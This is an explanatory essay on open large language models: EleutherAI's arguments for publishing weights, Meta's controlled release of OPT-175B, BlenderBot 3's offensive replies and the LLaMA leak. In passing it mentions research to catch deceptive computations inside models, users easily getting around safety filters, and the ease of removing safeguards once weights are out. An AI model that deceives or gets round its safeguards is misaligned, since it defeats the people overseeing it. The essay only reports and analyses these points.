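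Le Scao and colleagues claim only "competitive performance" for BLOOM on a wide range of tests, and better results after further training on many tasks at once. English makes up about 30% of BLOOM's training text by size, so comparing it with GPT-3 on English tests leaves out most of what it learned from. The Tsinghua team reported that GLM-130B beat GPT-3 by about one percentage point on a test of academic knowledge, four points on LAMBADA and nine on a collection of varied tasks. Cottier suspected that the team had publicised the tests on which GLM-130B did best, as developers tend to do, but he still judged it better than GPT-3 overall.

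These comparisons all reflect differences in test set-ups as well as differences between models. Researchers at Stanford tried to remove the differences in set-up in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) by running 30 models under the same conditions. Ten were open, seventeen offered limited access and three were closed. The researchers separated scenarios (what people use a model for) from metrics (the qualities people want it to have), so that they could assess more than accuracy. They also added 21 scenarios that mainstream evaluations had not used. Even under identical conditions, the results are open to some argument, because a fixed prompt can suit one model better than another.

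### Why a copy of the same size could be weaker

Developers who train a single very large model seldom learn why it falls short, because they cannot afford to retrain it with one thing changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this about OPT, but their account of the training points to a few likely causes.

One difference was the training data. Zhang and colleagues speculate that PaLM did better than other models, even allowing for its size, mostly because Google had better and more varied data. Meta used only eight of the Pile's 22 sources for OPT, including Common Crawl, Wikipedia and patents. It left out the rest because they seemed to make training unstable in a model of 1.3 billion parameters, or because it judged them otherwise unsuitable. OPT therefore lacked the Pile's biomedical papers, court opinions, program code and Stack Exchange questions. It had a large amount of Reddit conversation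 instead, which Zhang and colleagues blame for its stereotypes and toxic language.

OPT's training was also unstable. Hardware failed often, and the loss sometimes rose sharply instead of falling. When that happened, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. At one point it switched to a simpler training algorithm, but switched back when progress stalled. As a result, the learning rate changed in ways nobody had planned. Whether this reduced the model's accuracy is unknown.

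The remaining explanation concerns the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it reads. In March 2022, too late for GPT-NeoX-20B or OPT-175B, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for their training text. Their own model, Chinchilla, took as much computation as Gopher but divided it differently, with fewer parameters and more tokens, and clearly outperformed it. They also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

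loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. The next term shrinks as the model grows, and the last one shrinks as it reads more. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

so about four fifths of the avoidable loss came from too little text. More parameters would hardly have helped.

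Cottier used the formula to look for the cheapest model with the same predicted loss. It has about 15 billion parameters and reads 1.17 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate takes

6 × (1.5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ operations,

a third of what GPT-3 took.

This result explains why copying GPT-3's size was an expensive way to copy its quality. It cannot explain why OPT-175B scored below GPT-3, because the two models have the same number of parameters and Meta planned OPT-175B's training schedule around the same number of tokens, 300 billion. Both models were trained on too little text. Zhang and colleagues accept that their models may have been under-trained and suggest that further training on more data could improve them.

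A shortage of training text doesn't explain GPT-NeoX-20B's lower scores either. EleutherAI trained it on about 24 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3, and the formula predicts a loss of 2.04, only slightly worse than GPT-3's. The gap on TriviaQA was much wider than that small difference in loss suggests. With nine times as many parameters, GPT-3 can probably store more obscure facts, which matter far more on a trivia test than in the loss, an average over all kinds of text. The formula also describes models trained on DeepMind's data, whereas GPT-NeoX-20B was trained on the Pile.

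Still, Cottier's recipe soon gained some support when Amazon's AlexaTM, a similar model with 20 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on some tests in 2022. Cottier estimated that the final run for his 15-billion-parameter model would cost about $290,000 on hardware the developer already controlled, or just under $1 million at cloud prices. A volunteer group with a generous sponsor could have paid for that, but it would have needed more than four times as much text as the Pile contains.

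## EleutherAI's argument for releasing the weights

EleutherAI's volunteers knew that many people thought they should not publish their models. They responded in a 2021 blog post and in the 2022 GPT-NeoX-20B paper, in which Black and colleagues credit the post to Connor Leahy. In the post, they called AI safety one of the most important problems anyone could work on, but concluded that releasing a GPT-3-like model was "net good for society". Black and colleagues called the public release the most important contribution of their paper.

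Put together, the two texts make five claims:

1. Some important safety research requires the weights of large models.
2. Models of GPT-3's size are not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, since GPT-3 exists and has not caused one.
3. OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper and showed that such a model was possible.
4. Nobody can stop well-funded organisations from building these models, so secrecy mainly shuts out poorer researchers.
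5. Companies that keep a model behind an API make a show of safety and leave the real threats alone.

The need for research is the benefit of a release. Everything else in the list is there to show that the cost is small.

### Research that needs the weights

Interpretability research most clearly needs released weights, because it requires access to the model itself. EleutherAI also argued that some research needs large models, since some abilities appear only in them. For instance, worked examples in the prompt make a noticeable difference only once a model is big enough. The group also thought it quite possible that the first AI systems to transform society would be scaled-up versions of existing language models, in which case studying GPT-3-like models early would be useful later.

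Leahy gave an economic reason in *Episode 3*, a 2022 podcast from the Open Source Initiative, an organisation that promotes open-source software. Training a large model is extremely expensive, but experimenting on a trained one costs orders of magnitude less. EleutherAI could pay for training once, on behalf of everyone who wanted to run experiments.

Black and colleagues list five lines of research that might help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend:

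- working out a model's internal computations, to catch faulty or deceptive ones before they do harm;
- using what a model has learned about human values to train other systems;
- getting a model to write out its reasoning in steps that people can read;
- prompting a model to play a character with a goal, and testing whether this simulated agent is less inclined to seek power than other kinds of AI agent;
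- using models as assistants in alignment research.

Only the study of a model's internal computations clearly requires the weights. Using a model to train other systems usually means fine-tuning it, which some APIs allow. Researchers can do much of their other work by prompting a model through an API, as long as they can pay and the company doesn't change the model or close their accounts. EleutherAI did release a copy of the weights from every thousandth training step, which GPT-3's API didn't offer, and these copies let researchers see how a model's abilities develop.

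Some alignment researchers doubted that they needed a model larger than GPT-2. Leahy recalled in a 2022 interview that people had asked him to name three experiments that required one. He said he could have named three, but that the question missed the point because he had learned most of what he knew by building the models and studying them closely. His answer is a fair description of exploratory research but a weaker argument for releasing the weights, since EleutherAI's members could have learned the same things without publishing them.

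Researchers' need for the weights is a reason to give them to researchers. Justifying a public release takes further argument, which has to come from the other four claims.

### GPT-3's record so far

In 2021 EleutherAI argued that GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over the world, so it was "quite confident" that models of this scale could not end the world. It also saw a chance to do safety research before more dangerous models arrived.

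This is good evidence about the model acting on its own, since tens of thousands of developers had used GPT-3 by then. But they had used it on OpenAI's servers, under rules that OpenAI enforced, so their experience is weaker evidence of what people would do with an unsupervised copy. The evidence also rules out only the very worst outcome. Leahy accepted on the Open Source Initiative's podcast that people might use the released models for spam, or for something bad he had never thought of.

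GPT-3's record is also very weak evidence about later models, and EleutherAI did not claim otherwise. The post called it "very unclear" if and when larger models would develop far more dangerous abilities. The group also said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what it might do.

A quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3 and 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, and the post gives no guidance for models in between. Parameter count is also a poor measure of danger, as DeepMind's Chinchilla showed a year later by outperforming a much larger model. The other half of the limit, "unprecedented," is more useful. It amounts to a rule that a group may release roughly what others have already built and used without disaster, which requires someone else to go first and be open about what happened.

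Even that rule has a gap, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models. In the same 2022 interview, Leahy said that EleutherAI was the first to discover chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering. The group kept it secret at first because its members were alarmed by what it could do. Anyone who already has a model's weights benefits from every such discovery, and the developer can no longer take the model back.

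### How much damage the paper did

EleutherAI described the GPT-3 paper with a saying about the atomic bomb, that the only secret was that it was possible. The paper had shown that the method was simple and that more money would buy a better model. Black and colleagues likewise wrote in their release statement that the knowledge that larger models work drives progress, whereas any competent team can write its own version of the software.

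The post does not explain where the 99% comes from, and the number looks like a figure of speech, but much of the argument depends on it. If the paper did 99% of the total damage, all later releases by anyone can add at most 1%, so the research only has to be worth more than that to justify release.

Evidence from other large developers supports EleutherAI's argument. Rethink Priorities found that Google and DeepMind lacked little except the conviction that such models were useful. In *Publication decisions for large language models, and their impacts*, Cottier (2022) compared different kinds of publication and concluded that published algorithms and training settings did a lot to spread the technology, because they reduced the computing power needed for replication. He found that published code, datasets and trained models mattered less.

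But Cottier studied organisations that train their own models. People who will never train one need the weights, because even a detailed paper doesn't give them a usable model. They had to wait two years after GPT-3 before they could download a model of its size to their own machines.

EleutherAI reasoned that if "random volunteers on the internet" could build a large language model with donated computing, just about anyone could. Leahy's later account makes that hard to believe. He told the Open Source Initiative that when the project began, perhaps a few dozen people in the world really knew how to train large language models, all of them in big companies. EleutherAI's volunteers were exceptional and had a cloud company's support, yet they stopped at 20 billion parameters.

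The benefit EleutherAI promised also depends on most people being unable to build a model. Black and colleagues expected the release to help mainly "people who have less funding and infrastructure". Spammers and harassers often have little funding and no infrastructure either. A release that greatly helped poor researchers would probably help poor abusers too, so the group needed a reason to think that those abusers do not matter much.

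### Whom secrecy keeps out

EleutherAI argued for releasing the weights on the grounds that a few actors cause nearly all harm. The post's guess was that the most dangerous 1% would cause more than 99% of the damage. These actors would have the money to train their own model whatever EleutherAI did. Black and colleagues likewise thought that governments and companies able to train large models were far more likely to do large-scale harm than "a random individual". Leahy said on the podcast that if a few hackers in a cave could train such a model, the Russian government could buy a supercomputer and do the same.

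EleutherAI's argument is convincing when applied to states. Cottier estimates that all the computing behind OPT-175B cost about $6 million, which is little for a government, although a government would also have had to find the engineers.

The argument is less convincing for small-scale abuse. GPT-NeoX-20B runs on two high-end consumer graphics cards. In early 2021 Leahy told VentureBeat that anyone who wanted to flood the internet with extremist views would find it cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm, as autocratic governments already did. He also described an "inevitable trend" towards cheaper production of convincing digital content, which EleutherAI would not meaningfully change by releasing or withholding a model. If that trend is real, the troll farm's price advantage will not last, and people who could never have hired one will be able to run the equivalent at home. The post also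 gives no data for its assumption of a heavy tail. That assumption fits propaganda campaigns better than fraud or harassment, where many minor offenders can together do a lot of damage.

Black and colleagues also had a moral objection to secrecy. They wrote that people who argue against releasing language models do not propose to stop using the models themselves, only to keep them from others, and that nobody should take this position seriously. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, which was selling access to GPT-3 and had licensed it to Microsoft. But OpenAI's stated reason for withholding the weights was that a developer who runs the model can cut off harmful users, and one can accept that reason without thinking OpenAI especially virtuous.

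EleutherAI's complaint about concentration of control is stronger. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's paid API, and the company kept the model's training data secret. OpenAI therefore had a large say in who could study its own model's faults.

In response to the worry that a release would speed up the development of more powerful AI, Black and colleagues argued that the companies pushing hardest already had better models than GPT-NeoX-20B. This argument holds for the weights but is weaker for the Pile, which Black and colleagues mention AI21 Labs had confirmed using to train Jurassic-1. AI21 could probably have collected similar text without much trouble, so the Pile may have saved it only a little time.

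EleutherAI ended by warning that its argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release" and that other developers should think carefully about what, how and when they publish.

### "Security theatre"

EleutherAI criticized API-only access most harshly. Its post argued that keeping a model behind a commercial API costs a large company next to nothing and lets it claim to have contributed to safety, while cheap troll farms and the social media algorithms that spread disinformation carry on as before. The post compared language models to Photoshop, arguing that nobody had banned the program or restricted research on faked images, and that society had learned to live with it. It described limiting access to language models as "security through obscurity", which it said provides no security.

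In computer security, "security through obscurity" refers to systems that are safe only as long as nobody knows how they work. GPT-3 does not fit this description very well, because OpenAI had published its design and withheld the weights. The API was a form of access control, and it had some effect, since OpenAI reviewed applications and shut down uses such as spam.

The word "theatre" better fits the claim that an API solves the wider problem. OpenAI's checks covered only its own customers. They did nothing about text from other models and did not help teachers or forum moderators recognise machine-written text. EleutherAI was right that defences against these problems require research outside the company. But it did not show in its post that this research requires models anyone can download, or that delaying release by a few years would be useless to the people building the defences.

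Leahy made a similar argument when VentureBeat asked him about bias. He said companies would put such models into products whether or not anyone had examined them, so it was better for academics to have access and find the problems. He did not want to solve bias by censoring the training text, although EleutherAI had left some datasets out of the Pile because it considered them unacceptably biased.

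### The copy of GPT-2 that Leahy withheld

In 2019, two years before the post, Leahy was persuaded by the argument against releasing weights. He was a student at the time and had trained his own copy of the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had not yet released. According to his account in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the training took about a week on a group of Google's TPUs. He had announced that he would publish the weights and asked anyone who disagreed to explain why.

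An hour's conversation with OpenAI did not change Leahy's mind. The podcaster Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed him in 2022, writes that people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on alignment, convinced him that a release would set a "bad precedent". His copy was probably harmless, but a developer might one day have good reason to withhold a model, and that would work only if others were already in the habit of not undercutting such decisions. Leahy withheld his weights to show good faith.

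He admitted that the gesture involved little sacrifice, and reported in an *Addendum* to his announcement that his copy performed significantly worse than the original. *OpenGPT-2* describes how two master's students with no experience of language modelling replicated GPT-2 and chose instead to publish the result. They argued that many other people could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

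OpenAI released the full GPT-2 later in 2019, partly to help people detect its output. Others had released larger models in the meantime, but OpenAI kept to its planned schedule to give future developers a complete example of a staged release. The delay Leahy had deferred to thus ended within the year. GPT-3 had no such schedule, and anyone waiting for OpenAI to publish its weights might have waited forever. This difference may partly explain why the argument from precedent persuaded him in 2019 but not in 2021, though the 2021 post does not discuss it.

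### Speeding up AI and setting a precedent

Alignment researchers raised two main objections to EleutherAI's releases. One was that the group drew attention to scaling, making models better by making them bigger, and so hastened the arrival of dangerous AI. Leahy replied in 2022 that this was hindsight. In his view, people at OpenAI, Google and DeepMind had understood the significance of GPT-3 almost at once, and only alignment researchers had not.

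The other objection, which had stopped Leahy in 2019, was that others might conclude only that publishing large models was normal, however carefully EleutherAI explained its reasons. His remarks lend this some support. He told the Open Source Initiative that EleutherAI had never believed in releasing everything, but that several loosely associated groups did, and that he strongly disagreed with them.

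Trazzi tried to quantify these effects in an online discussion of his interview. He measured them against the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, so −1 means as much harm as the paper did and +1 means an equal amount of good. For each effect, he gave a range that he thought was 80% likely to contain the true value.

| Effect of EleutherAI's work | Trazzi's range |
|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 to −0.1 |
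| Interesting machine-learning researchers in scaling | −0.1 to −0.025 |
| Future open models built with the same tools | −1 to −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 to +0.2 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in alignment | +0.2 to +1 |
| Four of five core members moving into alignment work | +0.25 to +1 |
| Interesting alignment researchers in existing kinds of AI | +0.1 to +0.5 |
| Creating a place where the two groups could talk | +0.35 to +0.8 |

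Trazzi added up the ends of the ranges, got −1 to +3.275, and concluded that EleutherAI had plausibly done more good than harm. He knew that adding ranges this way is not proper statistics, and the numbers are his own guesses as a sympathetic observer.

Nearly all the good in Trazzi's estimates comes from people changing jobs and talking to one another. The two publications in the table, the Pile and GPT-J, together range from −0.8 to +0.1. By his figures, EleutherAI did good mainly as a community, and its releases alone were more likely to have done harm. His range for GPT-J also extends to 40% of the harm of the GPT-3 paper, far more than the 1% that EleutherAI's claim leaves for all later releases combined. A defender could answer that the community would never have formed without the project of building and releasing a GPT-3.

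Trazzi also asked what choice the group had once thousands of people had joined its server and the work was well under way, since it could hardly tell volunteers who had spent months on a model that it would not be published. Another participant replied that this was a good description of a general pattern that could lead to catastrophe. The objection is serious because a group that intends to judge each release on its merits must be able to decide against one, and that gets harder as volunteers put in more months of unpaid work.

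### Leahy and Biderman after 2022

In 2022 Leahy moved from volunteer work to running Conjecture, an alignment company whose policy was almost the reverse of EleutherAI's practice. Conjecture would not publish its models without a specific reason, and it kept research results private until it had judged them safe. Leahy expected to publish much of the work eventually, especially on interpretability. But he argued that a team trying to make a model safer might accidentally find a way to make it five times more efficient, and that nobody could take back a published result. He compared the policy to wearing a seat belt. He also wanted employees to be able to object to a publication without harming their careers.

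He saw no contradiction with his earlier work, since EleutherAI had always decided case by case. He conceded that some of EleutherAI's downstream effects might have been bad and that publishing GPT-J might have been a mistake, although on balance he thought it was not. He pointed to interpretability studies that had used the model, including one that edited individual facts stored in it.

His views on stopping AI development changed more. On the podcast in 2022, he called it hopeless to tell people not to build AI and said a shutdown was neither feasible nor desirable. An unsigned Prometheus Root profile, *Connor Leahy*, now presents him as a leading advocate of the "stop building this" position. It lists among his works *The Compendium* (2024), a book-length case that AI could cause human extinction. According to the biographical article *Connor Leahy*, he led Conjecture until 2026 and is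 now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI.

Leahy's later position bears on the 2021 argument, which relied heavily on the claim that well-funded developers could not be stopped. That argument could still be right about GPT-3, which was already out, because he later hoped to prevent much more powerful systems. But anyone who thinks governments can restrain the richest companies in the world has less reason to treat the spread of a technology as inevitable.

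Stella Biderman became EleutherAI's executive director and kept arguing for openness, but on different grounds. In late 2023 she submitted a statement, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, to a US Senate forum on AI. It does not use the 99% claim or limit the size of model that a group should release. Her main safety argument is that closed models are no safer than open ones and that their dangers are just hidden. She wrote that safety filters on commercial models are much better at making a model look safe than at making it safe, and that users get around them easily. She also accused companies of regularly suspending the accounts of researchers who tested the limits of their models. With EleutherAI's models, by contrast, anyone could search the training data, check whether it included their own writing and find out whether the model was repeating a passage or inventing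 one.

Weak filters on closed models are a good reason to distrust the companies' assurances, but they don't show that open models are safer, because someone with the weights can often remove the safeguards altogether. Openness helps a hospital or school that wants to know what it is deploying, which is the use Biderman stresses, but it does little to stop a user who wants to misuse the model. She also overstates how much inspection reveals when she says that questions about reliability and control are "very easy to answer" with open models. Leahy, who was optimistic about interpretability, had said a year earlier that researchers still had very little idea what happened inside these systems.

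In her statement, Biderman asked the government to fund computing for public research, noting that no American university had trained a language model of 20 billion parameters or more, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. She also warned that companies still willing to publish weights were increasingly hiding their training data. She wrote that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to be more open but was afraid to be, because American copyright law was unclear about training AI on other people's work.

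## How Meta controlled access to OPT-175B

Meta agreed with EleutherAI that researchers needed the weights of large models, but it did not think everyone else should have them. When it announced its OPT models on May 3, 2022, it let anyone download the smaller ones but asked people to apply for access to OPT-175B, which was as large as GPT-3.

### The request form and the licence

Seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, were open from the first day, and the 66-billion-parameter model followed on May 23. All of them came with the same noncommercial licence, although Meta described the 66-billion-parameter model as the largest open-source language model that anyone could use without restrictions, according to The Decoder (2022). The Hugging Face page for the 30-billion-parameter model at first showed the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, until a user asked about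 it in the forum thread *Facebook/opt-30b license*.

Anyone who wanted OPT-175B had to fill in a request form. Meta (2022) gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address at an academic institution or an industry research laboratory, and described their planned research in detail. Staff checked each form by hand for consistency and accuracy before the applicant received a download link.

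These criteria suited professors and company scientists best. Meta also considered people in government and civil society eligible, but charities and ministries do not have the kind of email address Meta prioritized, and many of their employees never publish papers. Meta alone decided who got access, although researchers at Stanford were proposing that a community board review such releases.

The licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *OPT-175B License 2022* reproduces, lets the holder copy, share and modify the software "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". It costs nothing, and the holder may not transfer it without Meta's written consent. It forbids:

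- commercial or production use;
- military use, or use "in the service of nuclear technology";
- surveillance, including research on surveillance;
- biometric processing, such as identifying people by their faces;
- anything that breaks the law or infringes other people's rights, including access from countries under a US embargo;
- getting around any protections or usage restrictions that Meta has built in.

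The bans on use also cover modified versions and "any data produced by the Software", so a licensee could not sell text generated by OPT-175B. The list does not include spam, disinformation or harassment, which OpenAI had watched for when it reviewed applications built on GPT-3. The restriction to research presumably rules them out, but the licence does not define research.

Meta was more lenient about dangerous applications. The licence warns that the software is unsuitable wherever a failure could cause serious injury, discrimination or a breach of privacy, but it lets holders use it in such cases at their own risk if they take suitable precautions. If a holder's use of the model leads to a lawsuit against Meta, the holder must cover Meta's losses, including its lawyers' fees.

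The licence ends automatically if the holder breaks its terms, and Meta can end it at any time by giving notice. The licence does not require the holder to delete the weights afterwards.

### Why Meta chose this arrangement

Zhang and colleagues gave three main reasons for sharing OPT-175B in this way. They wanted researchers to measure the faults of large language models before companies deployed them more widely. They also hoped to save the energy that other groups would use to train similar models. They wanted more people to help decide what counts as risk, harm or bias, and argued that the research community could do this only if it had models to study.

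Companies had already built hundreds of applications on GPT-3 by the time Meta released OPT-175B, so the hope of studying faults before deployment came rather late. OPT's noncommercial licence could only stop companies from building more applications with Meta's model. Access to the model could still help researchers a great deal. Meta AI pointed out that without direct access to large models, only organisations rich enough to own one could design ways to detect and reduce their harms.

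The energy argument supports sharing the weights but not restricting who gets them. Meta estimated that developing OPT-175B had produced a seventh of GPT-3's carbon emissions, and said that repeated attempts to replicate such models would add to total emissions. A group that Meta turned down would have had as much reason as before to train its own model, though very few could have afforded to.

Giving published researchers priority for access to OPT-175B conflicted with the goal of wider participation, because the new participants would mostly come from institutions that already had influence in the field. Anyone could study the smaller models, which Meta had trained on the same text with similar settings so that researchers could isolate the effect of size.

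Meta also had business reasons to publish. The Decoder noted that the company wanted to use language models for social media moderation and voice assistants, and that the release would make Meta more attractive to young AI researchers. The licence let Meta benefit from outside research on the model but barred competitors from building products on it.

The licence and these business reasons also applied to the smaller models. Only OPT-175B had a request form, which added a check on who was asking and why. Meta said it had made its precautions stricter at first and would refine them before considering access beyond research. That makes sense as a way to limit misuse, but Meta did not explain what misuse was possible with 175 billion parameters but not with 66 billion.

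### OPT's toxicity and bias

In Meta's own tests, OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which gave Meta reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 text openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, had OPT-175B continue each one 25 times by 20 tokens, and estimated how likely the continuations were to be toxic. All three models produced more toxic text when the openings were more toxic.

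The table gives their main results for stereotypes and hate speech. On CrowS-Pairs, a model with no preference for stereotyped sentences would score 50. The hate speech score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses racist or sexist statements or flags harmless ones.

| Test | Better score | GPT-3 (through the API) | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all categories | Lower | 67.2 | 69.5 |
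| CrowS-Pairs, race | Lower | 64.7 | 68.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | Lower | 62.6 | 65.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | Lower | 73.3 | 68.6 |
| StereoSet, stereotype score | Lower | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| Hate speech, no worked examples | Higher | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| Hate speech, one worked example | Higher | 0.616 | 0.713 |
| Hate speech, several examples and three possible answers | Higher | 0.672 | 0.812 |

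The two models' stereotype scores differ by only a few points, and both are well above 50. OPT-175B's training text includes Reddit discussions, which may explain why it recognises hate speech better and also writes toxic text more readily.

The comparison with GPT-3 is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI's API may include safety controls. In another version of the hate speech test, which gave several worked examples and allowed only yes or no answers, GPT-3 scored 0.354, far below its score without examples, while OPT-175B scored 0.759. Such a large drop suggests that something in the prompt or the API interfered with GPT-3, so this version is weak evidence of which model understands hate speech better.

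Zhang and colleagues also compared OPT-175B with BlenderBot 1, an older and much smaller Meta chatbot that its developers had fine-tuned on selected conversations. In safety tests where lower scores are better, the two were almost equal on harmless topics (0.033 for OPT-175B, 0.028 for BlenderBot 1), but on unsafe topics OPT-175B scored 0.567 and BlenderBot 1 scored 0.250. OPT-175B's larger size had not made it safer in conversation, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that anyone who wanted to use it for dialogue should first fine-tune it on similar selected data.

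Meta's researchers found that OPT-175B often produced toxic language and harmful stereotypes even from fairly innocent prompts, and that prompts designed to provoke such output were "trivial to find". They didn't apply any of the several known methods for reducing these problems because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3. They judged that "this technology is premature for commercial deployment".

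OPT-175B's bias and toxicity are a good reason for the ban on commercial use but a weaker reason for the request form. Zhang and colleagues published bias and toxicity results only for OPT-175B, but the 66-billion-parameter model, which anyone could download, was trained on the same Reddit discussions and probably had much the same faults.

### Who got the weights and who could run them

By July 26, 2022, twelve weeks after announcing OPT-175B, Meta had received access requests from more than 4,500 people and institutions and had given access to 668 "entities" in 49 countries. These included about 300 universities and 80 industry research laboratories, but Meta did not describe the other 290 or so.

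That is about 56 approvals a week and, at most, one for every seven requests. The real success rate may have been higher, since several people at the same university could each have sent a request and Meta may have counted them as one entity. Meta was also widening access gradually, so some of the remaining applicants were probably still waiting. It did not publish how many requests it had refused or how long applicants typically waited.

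Access to OPT-175B was still much broader than access under OpenAI's academic programme in 2020, and Meta gave applicants the model itself, along with the code and the training logbook.

Meta listed eleven kinds of research that applicants had proposed, including protein design, quantum physics, mathematical proofs, text compression and translation for languages with little written material. None is clearly a study of OPT-175B's own faults, although Meta had given such studies as the main reason for the release. The list comes from a post about applications of the model, which may have left those studies out. If the list is representative, many applicants simply wanted a free model of GPT-3's size.

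Approved applicants still had to pay for hardware, so a university without a suitable server could pass Meta's checks and be unable to run the model. A chatbot of the same size, which Meta built from OPT-175B, needed 384 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*, a page from Meta's platform for dialogue research. That would just fit on five of the 80-gigabyte processors that Meta used for training. The chatbot's 30-billion-parameter version needed 56 gigabytes, which fits on one.

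Outside developers made OPT-175B a little easier to run. A copy of the GitHub page for *Metaseq*, Meta's training code, recommends Alpa, a separate software project that could spread the model over older processors. A university could use a cluster it already had, though the model still needed about as much memory in total.

The OPT-175B licence bans commercial and production use, so a cloud company could not have sold access to the model. It was less clear whether a university could run it free of charge for colleagues elsewhere, because the licence allows sharing for noncommercial research but also bars the holder from passing on the rights. The same licence covered the smaller OPT models, which anyone could download, and it does not mention the application process for OPT-175B.

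### BlenderBot 3

On August 5, 2022, Meta put a chatbot built from OPT-175B on a public website. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe fine-tuning OPT-175B on a large collection of conversations and question-answering tasks so that it could handle each step of a reply. When a user sent a message, the model first decided whether to search the internet. If so, it wrote a query, picked out a useful passage from the results, and used that passage to write its answer. It could also store short notes about the user and look them up later in the conversation.

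Human evaluators rated 64.8% of responses from BlenderBot 3, a fine-tuned version of OPT-175B, as good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B given only a few worked examples. To make the chatbot safer, the team added a separate program that checked users' messages and the chatbot's replies for unsafe content, along with a list of suspect words. If either check flagged something, the chatbot changed the subject.

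Despite these checks, users reported within days that the chatbot had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and claimed that Donald Trump was still president, according to *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022). According to *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022), the chatbot became offensive almost as soon as people could use it.

Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, answered in a note that the company added to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She called the responses painful to see but said that public trials were necessary before such systems could become products. Users had given feedback on 260,000 messages and flagged 0.11% of the chatbot's responses as inappropriate, or somewhat fewer than 300. This low rate probably leaves out many inappropriate responses, because only a quarter of participants gave feedback, and someone who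 agrees with a stereotype, or who coaxed the chatbot into repeating one for fun, has little reason to report it.

Three months before Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3, Zhang and colleagues had called OPT's technology premature for commercial use. The release did not directly contradict them, because Meta was not selling the chatbot and had fine-tuned it on conversations, as they advised. Users also had to be adults in the United States and confirm that they understood it was for research and entertainment. But Meta could test its model on the general public, while its licensees would have had to show that doing the same was research and not a "production" use.

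Meta released its chatbot under the same arrangement as OPT. Anyone could download the versions with 3 and 30 billion parameters, and the same groups of researchers could apply for the largest. Meta later published more than 353,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, along with over 155,000 pieces of feedback, according to ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Some of this material is probably more useful to safety researchers than the weights alone would have been.

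### Too closed, or too open

Open-source advocates had good reason to say that OPT was not really open. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires a licence to allow any use, including business use, and Meta's does not. Meta also did not release the training text it had assembled from public collections. IET quotes Pineau as saying that letting others scrutinise one's work is an important part of research, but a scientist who doubted a published finding about OPT-175B could repeat the experiment only if Meta approved them too.

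The opposite complaint is that Meta had given up control, since it could cancel a licence but not take back the weights. The risk of a leak also grows with every approval. If each of n holders independently has a probability p of letting its copy escape, through carelessness or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of the 668 holders had, for illustration, an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁶⁸, or about 49%. One leak would be enough to defeat the access controls, since anyone could copy the file again. Meta could have lowered the risk by choosing holders more carefully or approving fewer people, but the second option would have defeated its aim of spreading the research.

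Both complaints are right, because they concern different people. The access restrictions held back those who respected them, such as a start-up that wanted a legal product or a researcher without the right credentials. They did much less to stop anyone willing to use a stolen copy. For OPT-175B, the hardware needed to run the model was probably a bigger obstacle to such people than the access form.

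Meta also restricted access to LLaMA, which Fortune (2023) described as newer and more advanced than OPT-175B. It announced the model on February 24, 2023, and approved researchers case by case. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly over file-sharing networks, according to CyberScoop. Vice reported that 4chan users claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines. Meta did not deny the leak. It said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but defended its approach as the one it had used for earlier models. In June, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta's vetting and safeguards appeared to have been minimal (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but Meta could not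 withdraw the weights once they were on 4chan.

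## The published training records of OPT-175B and BLOOM

Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B only to applicants it approved, but it let anyone read how its engineers trained the model. Along with the paper, it published its training code, metaseq, and the engineers' logbook of problems and attempted fixes. The code repository also contains a set of notes called "Chronicles of training OPT-175B", according to a copy of its front page at Ecosyste.ms. BigScience published its training records for BLOOM while training was still under way.

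Meta AI said it was following publication guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and nonprofits, and from NIST, the US standards agency. It wanted other researchers to build on its work, and it pointed out that the notes also showed how much computing and staff time the model had taken, much of which a paper giving only the final settings would leave out.

### Hardware failures

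Because the GPUs in a training run combine their results after every step, one broken chip stops all the others. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* puts the failure rate of an H100, a later Nvidia chip, at about one per 50,000 hours. For a cluster of N chips, the average time between failures is then

50,000 hours / N

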